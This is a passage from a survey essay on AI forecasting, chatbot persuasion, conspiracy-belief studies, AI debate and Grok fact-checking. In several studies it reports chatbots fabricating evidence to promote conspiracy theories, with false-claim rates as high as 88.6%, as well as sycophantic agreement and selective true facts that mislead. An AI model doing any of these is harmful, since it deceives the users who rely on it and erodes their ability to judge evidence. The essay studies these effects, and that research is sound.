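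People who copy a forecast, even a perfect one, may miss the benefits of working it out themselves. Harford compares this to having AI write an essay, which spares the user the thinking. He also cites research by Tetlock and others which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation, probably because good forecasting requires an open mind. Just reading a forecast is unlikely to have that effect.

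### Info finance and markets for small questions

Buterin uses "info finance" to mean starting with a fact somebody wants to know and then designing a market to find it out. He is less interested in familiar uses such as election betting than in the many small questions that too few people would trade on, such as which of several software projects will prove useful. Deep funding, his method for dividing money among open-source projects, applies a similar idea.

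AI could make such markets practical by making it cheaper to take part. If correcting a wrong price would earn $20, an analyst who needs an hour to study the question will ignore it. An AI trader that can do the research for $1 would have an expected profit of $19. Whoever wants the answer could provide the $20.

Thin markets, which have little money in them, are also cheap to manipulate. If someone pushes a price from 50 to 70 cents to make an event look more likely, a trader who knows that 50 is right expects to gain 20 cents on every contract sold. Manipulation therefore gives informed traders a reason to correct the price, as long as they notice it and have enough money. AI traders could watch thousands of small markets at once. But a bot that treats the price as evidence, as the system in the Financial Times test did, might follow the manipulator instead of correcting the price. If most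 traders were bots of that kind, the price would reflect little besides their reactions to each other's trades.

Insider trading is harder to judge. An official who bets on a secret decision makes the price more accurate, which is the purpose of the market, but takes money from traders who had no way of knowing. In January 2026, a new Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him, which raised suspicions of inside knowledge. If ordinary traders expect to lose to insiders, they may leave. Prices can also expose secrets, and a government might reasonably not want anyone to profit from revealing a military operation.

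People can also bet on something and then make it happen. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet he or his colleagues would say. The stakes were small and he was evidently joking, but he decided the outcome. The smaller the question, the more likely one person can decide the outcome, which is a serious problem for a plan to build markets on small questions.

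### Forethought's tools for strategic awareness

Most people will never trade on a prediction market or run a forecasting bot. Forethought proposes three tools that would give them forecasts more directly.

Ambient superforecasting would work like a web search. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn this into several precise questions, estimate a probability for each, and explain how these questions might differ from what the user meant. It would also warn users about subjects on which its record was poor. The AI forecasters described above already do much of this, and developers can keep improving them by checking their forecasts against the outcomes.

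Scenario planning on tap would explore the possible consequences of a decision. The user would describe a situation, and AIs would play the main people and organisations. Another AI, the "game master", would decide what their choices led to. After hundreds of runs, the system would report common outcomes and turning points.

This is much harder to check. If 400 of 500 runs end in a trade war, the 80% reflects the game master's behaviour, and a bias in its judgement would affect all 500 runs. Forethought suggests testing the method on past events, using models trained only on text from before those events. Until such tests succeed, it is safer to use the tool to find overlooked possibilities than to estimate their likelihood.

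The third tool would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information that investigative journalists and intelligence agencies do. A reader could click on a company's announcement and see who stood to gain, the plausible explanations and the evidence for each. Forethought recognises that plausible theories about people's motives are easy to produce, and that it is sometimes impossible to learn which is true. People with private information would keep their advantage, and might learn to reveal only what misled the system.

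Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users of these tools at first, because good results may take a lot of time and computing power. This adds to its concern about unequal access, since rich organisations could buy the best foresight. Forethought thinks the tools would do more good than harm if many people had them, but says this judgement is worth revisiting.

A public record of forecasts gives outsiders some protection against a biased AI forecaster. But it wouldn't reveal bias in a system that was unbiased on a thousand ordinary questions and skewed only on the few that mattered to its owner. Comparing forecasts from independent developers' systems would help reveal such a bias, provided the systems didn't all copy the same prediction market.

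### From a forecast to a decision

People making decisions usually need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they choose one option instead of another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind superforecasters, and a new test is under way.

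Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to the wrong decision. In a hypothetical period of 100 years, a central bank sometimes cuts interest rates, mostly when a recession is coming.

| | Unemployment rises after a cut | Unemployment rises without a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Recession coming | 12 of 16 years (75%) | 4 of 4 years (100%) |
| No recession coming | 0 of 4 years (0%) | 8 of 76 years (11%) |
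| All years | 12 of 20 years (60%) | 12 of 80 years (15%) |

Rate cuts are associated with lower unemployment in both kinds of year. But a forecaster who knew only whether the bank would cut rates would correctly predict a 60% chance of rising unemployment after a cut and a 15% chance without one. A politician who saw these forecasts might conclude that cuts destroy jobs.

The solution is to compare years that are alike in other respects. Alexander says an AI forecaster could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team. Somebody would still have to think of the right factors. To test whether AI can separate cause from coincidence, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

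Other questions, such as those about 2040, resolve too late to show whom to trust today, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to them. AI progress is a worrying example. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. One such miss could be bad luck, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated progress over 18 months. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic but closer. Forecasting therefore seems least reliable on a subject that Forethought especially wants help with.

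Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that hospitals will run out of beds, and the health ministry responds by opening temporary wards. If the wards prevent the shortage, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 even though it was useful. The ministry could instead ask what would happen if it did nothing, but once it acts, nobody can check the answer. Harford also raises the possibility that the companies that publish forecasts are powerful enough to deliberately help bring them about.

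Greater accuracy has no practical value unless it changes a decision. If a government will order vaccines whenever it estimates the chance of an outbreak at more than 10%, improving its estimate from 30% to 50% makes no difference, but improving it from 8% to 12% could matter a great deal because the government would then order vaccines. The tournaments measure accuracy and don't record whether anyone acted on the forecasts.

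There is little evidence that officials use forecasts. Some organisations pay Good Judgment for forecasts to help with real decisions, but Alexander says that it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously. He expects people who work on AI safety to be more willing to use them in policy and grant-making. Forethought adds that somebody inside an organisation has to risk their reputation to get a new tool adopted. A minister has an obvious reason not to take that risk if a published forecast gives their project a 15% chance of finishing on time.

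## Chatbots that change beliefs about conspiracies and politics

Accurate information helps only people who are willing to believe it, and psychologists have often thought that people who believe conspiracy theories are not. One common explanation is that people hold these beliefs because doing so meets a need, such as feeling in control or unique, so evidence should do little to change their minds.

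In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs had failed because the evidence they used was too general. A committed believer may know dozens of supposed flaws in the official story, and most people who doubt the conspiracy can't explain them all. A language model can respond to almost any of them within seconds.

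### Arguing with believers

In the experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a short statement, and people rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, and people rated the statement again. A comparison group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

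In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group. Of the people whose theory the chatbot had challenged, 27.4% ended up below 50, compared with 2.4% of the others. In the second experiment, the fall was 12.3 points. Belief fell even among people who considered their theory extremely important to their worldview, though only by about 6 points. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound.

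The chatbot's claims also seem to have been accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the checked claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%. The figures above for the separate experiments are the original ones, so they may be slightly off.

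Later experiments make it unlikely that the result was a fluke. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, when conspiracy theories about it were new. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand reports that conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet weakened such beliefs in an experiment with 1,224 people. Participants who had disliked Jews also came to view them more favourably.

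### Facts, tone or faith in machines

People might have changed their minds because the facts were good, because the chatbot was patient and polite, or because they assumed a machine would be neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
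|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the original. That chatbot still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half the original effect, so politeness or apparent neutrality may still have helped a little.

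A second experiment, with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, found that a single message answering the person's own reasons had most of the effect of a full conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the single message, by 14.6 after a full conversation, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else.

Trust in AI can't be the main explanation either. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but those with low trust still changed theirs by about 11 points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, and beliefs fell by a similar amount. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed even though people can tell they are AI.

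Appealing to people's values doesn't seem to add much to presenting the facts. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. A chatbot that tailored its case to each person's values did no better than one that tailored the information. Both chatbots checked people's claims against the facts, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of appealing to values alone.

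In the first 2024 experiment, the chatbot also moved people further if they were more willing to revise their beliefs when the evidence changed. The difference was about 4 points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring this willingness. One would expect this if people were weighing the evidence, but they completed the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so the conversation might have influenced their answers.

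This is fairly good evidence that the facts caused most of the change in belief. But the chatbot without facts also lacked sources, precise figures and logical arguments, which make a message look well informed. To tell whether people respond to real evidence or only to the appearance of it, a study must also test a chatbot that argues for falsehoods.

### Chatbots that campaign

Political experiments assign chatbots to opposing sides. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a chatbot assigned to support one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish national election. A further experiment concerned a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs.

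Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 35 people who had said they wouldn't vote for Trump changed their minds after talking with a chatbot that supported him. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris persuaded one in 21 of those who had been unwilling to vote for her. In Canada and Poland, about one participant in ten said they would change their vote. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

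Facts mattered here too. Chatbots that couldn't use them were much less persuasive, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. Both sides' chatbots gained votes by using facts, but Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Instructions to be truthful didn't remove this difference.

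These experiments can't show whether voters' judgement improved, because a preference for a candidate is neither true nor false. A voter may be right to switch sides after learning something relevant about a tax plan, but is misled if the claim that changed their mind was false.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes chatbots persuasive, in experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation with a chatbot. On average, they moved 9.4 percentage points further towards the chatbot's side than people who had no such conversation.

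| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, so the 3.5-point gain probably came from OpenAI's later training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, this model selected the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates.

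This method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. The small model can run on a laptop. Buterin wants people to run their own AI so that no company controls it, but a propagandist who does this can also avoid a company's safeguards.

The small gain from personal information is surprising, because many people fear that AI will exploit what it knows about them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The single message in *Just the Facts* probably came closer to a full conversation because, unlike a generic message, it addressed the reader's own reasons.

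Changes in political opinions also faded more than changes in conspiracy beliefs. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the change. Perhaps they had heard the other side's arguments again in the meantime, whereas few people who stop believing the moon landing was faked regularly hear that theory defended.

### Why the most persuasive models were less accurate

Persuasion rose by about 0.3 percentage points with each additional checkable claim in a conversation, and an AI system can produce such claims faster than any person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than skilled human opponents, including four world champion debaters. Those contests took place in writing, where the speed and volume of information matter a lot.

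The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the older one.

Under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. In the average conversation, 16.0% of 5.6 claims were inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation was therefore about seven times as high:

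22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6

5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9

The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 5 to 16, but people had no easy way to tell them from the many additional false ones.

False claims may not make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims had no detectable advantage over accurate ones. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

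If that is right, developers can make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy appeared when models were pushed to persuade or to supply as many facts as possible.

### The same chatbot on both sides

The most direct comparison of true and false positions is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the true position. A tool that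 favours truth should therefore have changed people's beliefs more when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
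| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

For both versions of GPT-4o without the accuracy instruction, the difference in effect between promoting and refuting the theories was small enough to be due to chance. Among the newer models, two were better at promoting the theories and one was better at refuting them. So when the models were free to invent evidence, dialogue did not consistently move average belief more towards the truth than away from it.

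One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

In the first experiment, participants also liked the misleading chatbot better. They rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more than it did among people whose chatbot argued against the theory. A company that used these ratings to choose between the chatbots would have chosen the misleading one. Participants had picked theories they found partly plausible, so a chatbot that agreed may have been more pleasant to talk to, which is one of the dangers of sycophancy.

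Arguing for the truth produced large changes in belief more often than arguing against it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading chatbot more often persuaded people that the theory might have some merit.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and stated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points. The posts were hypothetical, but the result gives some reason to hope that false beliefs acquired from a chatbot would spread less readily than corrections.

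All these people started out undecided. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot could convince people who firmly rejected a theory, who would probably be harder to persuade.

### How accurate facts can mislead

GPT-4o still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points when given the accuracy instruction. In the experiments without that instruction, the most accurate quarter of conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by about 11 points. A chatbot can create a false impression using only true statements. For example, it can mention that a government once lied about a secret programme and that it has also denied the new allegation, leaving the listener to connect the two.

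A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 20 independent facts bear on a theory. Six support it, and each of them doubles the odds that it is true. The other 14 count against it, and each halves the odds. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all 20 should end up nearly certain that the theory is false:

2⁶ / 2¹⁴ = 1/256, or a probability of about 0.4%

A chatbot that mentions only the six supporting facts produces the opposite result:

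2⁶ = 64, or a probability of about 98%

The listener does the arithmetic correctly in both cases, but in the second mistakenly treats six selected facts as if they were all the evidence.

A more suspicious listener would discount the six facts, because a well-informed chatbot could find six facts to support almost any theory. But someone this suspicious of every chatbot would learn nothing from one that was telling the truth.

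A chatbot can exploit the same weakness with less effort by inventing facts. A made-up laboratory report looks like a real one in a chat window, and few people stop mid-conversation to check. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that AI persuasion relies on statements that "look and function like facts", whether or not they are true.

### Whether being led to evidence counts as reasoning

Costello, Pennycook and Rand are optimistic about the people in their experiments, because many believers gave up a conspiracy theory when they met good evidence against it, as a reasonable person should. Someone else chose the evidence, but that is true of most of what people learn. A pupil who follows a proof has understood it, even though the teacher picked the steps.

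A pupil can check that a proof has no missing steps, but a listener can't see which facts about 9/11 a chatbot left out. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the political experiments, Argyle writes that following the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The participant whose belief in the aircraft-chemicals theory reached 99% was also responding to what looked like evidence.

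I think both sides are right about something, but the reply matters more to anyone deciding whether to build such a tool.

In the experiments, removing the facts removed most of the effect, which supports the optimists' view that facts can change people's minds. Whether people move closer to the truth depends on who chose the facts and what instructions the model had.

### Accuracy, disclosure and correction

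The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only accurate arguments. In the experiments with GPT-4o, this instruction cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the model's arguments against the theories remained about as effective.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't do so. Often it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it kept about 64% of its usual effect, or 7.6 points. Together these come close to the measured rise:

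0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.3

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the refusals. By this rough calculation, however, the weaker arguments contributed more, since they alone reduce the effect from 11.9 points to 7.6.

Among conversations in which the model would have argued either side, arguing against the conspiracy theories had an advantage of about 3 points over arguing for them (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). This is the best available estimate of how much dialogue favours truth when both sides have to be accurate. The advantage rises to about 6 points when refusals are included, and is close to zero when the model isn't instructed to be accurate.

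GPT-5.2 behaved much like this without being asked. The researchers had given all the newer models permission to invent evidence, but GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was told to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, though Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied.

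This protection depends on the developer's judgement of what is true. Too few of the theories were true for the experiment to show how GPT-5.2 would handle a real conspiracy that officials still deny. The election experiments give reason for caution, because models told to be truthful were still less accurate on one side. A developer's safeguards also wouldn't restrain someone who trained a small open model to persuade.

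Telling people that a chatbot is meant to change their minds does little to protect them from being persuaded. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.1 points among people who knew the chatbot's purpose and by 10.9 among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Nature Asia, the voters in the election experiments also knew that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Honest and dishonest tools alike can therefore disclose their purpose and remain almost as persuasive.

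Stronger warnings have side effects. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested the effect of warning people that an AI system is politically biased. The warnings made the AI less persuasive, but they also made people trust chatbots less in general and less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. The conversations were about common misconceptions, so the warnings made it harder to correct people's false beliefs as well as to mislead them.

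Corrections worked well in the laboratory. After the first experiment, a second chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one, and belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But this chatbot knew which false claims each person had heard and replied immediately. Outside the laboratory, someone using a chatbot to deceive the public would not provide such a correction.

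### Two AIs before a human judge

Debate addresses the problem of missing facts more directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides which is right. Each system has a reason to point out what the other has left out.

In the example with 20 facts, suppose each debater has time for six. Six facts for the theory and six against it cancel out, which leaves the judge at 50%. This is much better than 98%, but the judge still doesn't know that 14 facts count against the theory and only six support it. Debate has to do more than give both sides equal time. If the debater on the true side can also show that three of the opponent's facts prove nothing, the judge gets much closer to the truth:

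2³ / 2⁶ = 1/8, or a probability of about 11%

In an early experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story they had not read. When two people who knew the story argued for different answers and quoted passages from it, judges were right 84% of the time. With one human adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, they were right 74% of the time. When the adviser did argue for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time.

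AI debaters brought no such benefit. Accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with a single AI adviser. The AIs quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates had already been quoted. These results reflect the models of 2023, and newer ones are far better at finding relevant evidence.

A story also has a fixed text that settles disputes, which public controversies usually lack. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applied the method to contested factual claims, about which judges may already have opinions. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false. They debated for three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question either copy. Other judges heard from a single copy assigned to defend one side. All the judges gave a verdict and a confidence level before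 and after, and the debates helped people assess the claims.

The single adviser in both experiments had to defend its assigned answer, even when that answer was wrong. An adviser that was free to give its honest opinion would be harder for debate to outperform, and would also be quicker. Debate is therefore most valuable when people have reason to doubt the adviser's honesty.

Two copies of the same model may also share a blind spot, and then neither would mention the missing fact. Using models from rival developers would reduce this risk and make it harder for one company to decide what both sides say. People would still have to want to follow the debate. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a paid study, and following an argument between two AIs takes even more patience.

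## Everyday chatbots as fact-checkers and advisers

Many people already ask chatbots whether something is true or what they should do. Most of these chatbots are general products that people also use to write emails and fix computer code. Even in conversations about politics, 89.5% of users' messages ask for information, writing or help with documents, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Any effect these chatbots have on people's reasoning is therefore mostly a side effect of ordinary use.

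### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Anyone on X can reply to a post, tag Grok and ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers in public. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI tool, between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

Grok's answers on X come quickly but reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on the platform. The median answer took 2.7 minutes and had 44 views. A Community Notes correction took a median of 21 hours to appear, but was then visible to everyone who saw the post.

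Grok's verdicts often differ from those of professional fact-checkers, who also differ from one another. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites figures from the same research for 188 posts and the Grok-3 model, where the two rates were much closer, at 57.9% and 59.3%.

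These percentages don't measure accuracy. Two fact-checkers can disagree because one calls a claim false and the other misleading. Outright contradictions are rarer, but on 13.6% of the posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, one bot chose "true" and the other "false", so at least one of them was badly wrong.

Breaking news seems especially difficult for chatbots to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and conflicting verdicts during the fighting of June 2025, and RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports similar problems in March 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. In the first hours of a war, there may be no professional fact-checks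 to cite.

Grok can also tell people that a post is true, which Community Notes can't do. X lets volunteers write notes confirming a post but never shows those notes to the public, so Community Notes can't help people who wrongly reject an accurate post. Wack and Warren studied posts that users had questioned in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes verifying questioned posts, and readers saw none of them.

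However, users have little basis for checking the verdicts. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. Requiring a tool to cite its sources can also help make it more truthful.

### Each party's own fact-checker

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties more often questioned posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated those posts inaccurate.

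Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions depended on their party, which didn't happen when the verdict was attributed to Perplexity. If each side comes to trust only its own chatbot, accurate verdicts may fail to persuade the people who most need them.

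Nobody outside xAI, Grok's developer, approves the chatbot's answers, whereas volunteers have to approve each Community Note. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

### Whether Grok is replacing Community Notes

X added Grok to conversations in March 2025. Indicator reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before the launch to project how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

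Three months is too short to project a trend from with much confidence, and the method attributes to Grok the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The American presidency changed hands in the months before the launch, which may have made volunteers unusually busy. Volunteers may also have been getting tired. Indicator reports that *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found possible signs of fatigue among contributors. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes. They suspect that people use chatbots instead of notes, but say their data can't show that Grok caused the fall.

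Bobek and colleagues, by contrast, found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to receive a visible note, and they regard the two systems as complementary. But all their data come from after the launch. If Grok had led some volunteers to stop writing notes altogether, every post would have lost potential notes, and a comparison between posts wouldn't show the loss.

The evidence makes some replacement plausible but doesn't show how much occurred. The R Street Institute found human writers still active a year after Grok's launch. If people do switch to Grok, the public loses something even when Grok is right, because one person gets a quick answer while thousands of other readers never see a correction.

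### An early fact-checker that didn't help

People can also become worse at judging news when an AI system checks it for them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this with an early version of ChatGPT in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023; final version in PNAS, 2024). More than 2,000 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of which were true, and some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline.

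| ChatGPT's assessment | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT would have scored 90% on a test that used only false headlines. But its assessments did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by people did. Participants became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines it had labelled "unsure", perhaps because they took "unsure" to mean that a headline might well be true.

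Newer models have largely corrected this earlier failure to confirm true claims. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave a clear verdict on about 78% of the posts it answered questions about. When they asked Perplexity to judge a sample of the same posts, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The two systems could share some mistakes, but Grok clearly wasn't calling everything false. The accuracy gain in Renault and colleagues' survey experiment also suggests that the 2023 result no longer describes AI fact-checks in general.

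Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models chose from six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They performed poorly, but did better when given evidence that the researchers had selected. In everyday use, someone would have to select that evidence or build a system that does it well.

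### Chatbots compared with search engines

Whether a chatbot leaves people better informed depends on what they would have used otherwise. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared chatbots with ordinary search engines in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In their survey after the 2024 British election, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one for political information relevant to their vote. That came to about 13% of eligible voters.

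The researchers then recruited 1,147 people and asked how far they agreed with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person researched two of the four subjects, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and then rated the statements again. Research raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones. This gain in discernment was 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and it differed by only 0.02 between chatbots and search, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

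Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found much the same in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned more with ChatGPT than with no help, but not substantially more than with Google. These results are reassuring about accuracy but give little support to the idea that chatbots are already making citizens much better informed.

In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed the average result. This seems to conflict with experiments in which chatbots meant to persuade people did change their political opinions, but opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If a flattering chatbot makes 50 people who accept a false claim more confident that it is true, and 50 who reject it equally more confident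 that it is false, average belief stays the same. The participants also had a research task to complete, so they may have asked for facts more often than for agreement.

The chatbots in these trials were older models, and most current ones can search the web. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their links, so chatbots and search engines have become harder to tell apart.

Some studies only ask people whether they learned anything. Users of an experimental voting-advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) gave a median answer of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood the political landscape better. Those who were already frequent chatbot users reported larger gains, which may reflect enthusiasm for chatbots as much as knowledge.

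### Practising with AI and working without it

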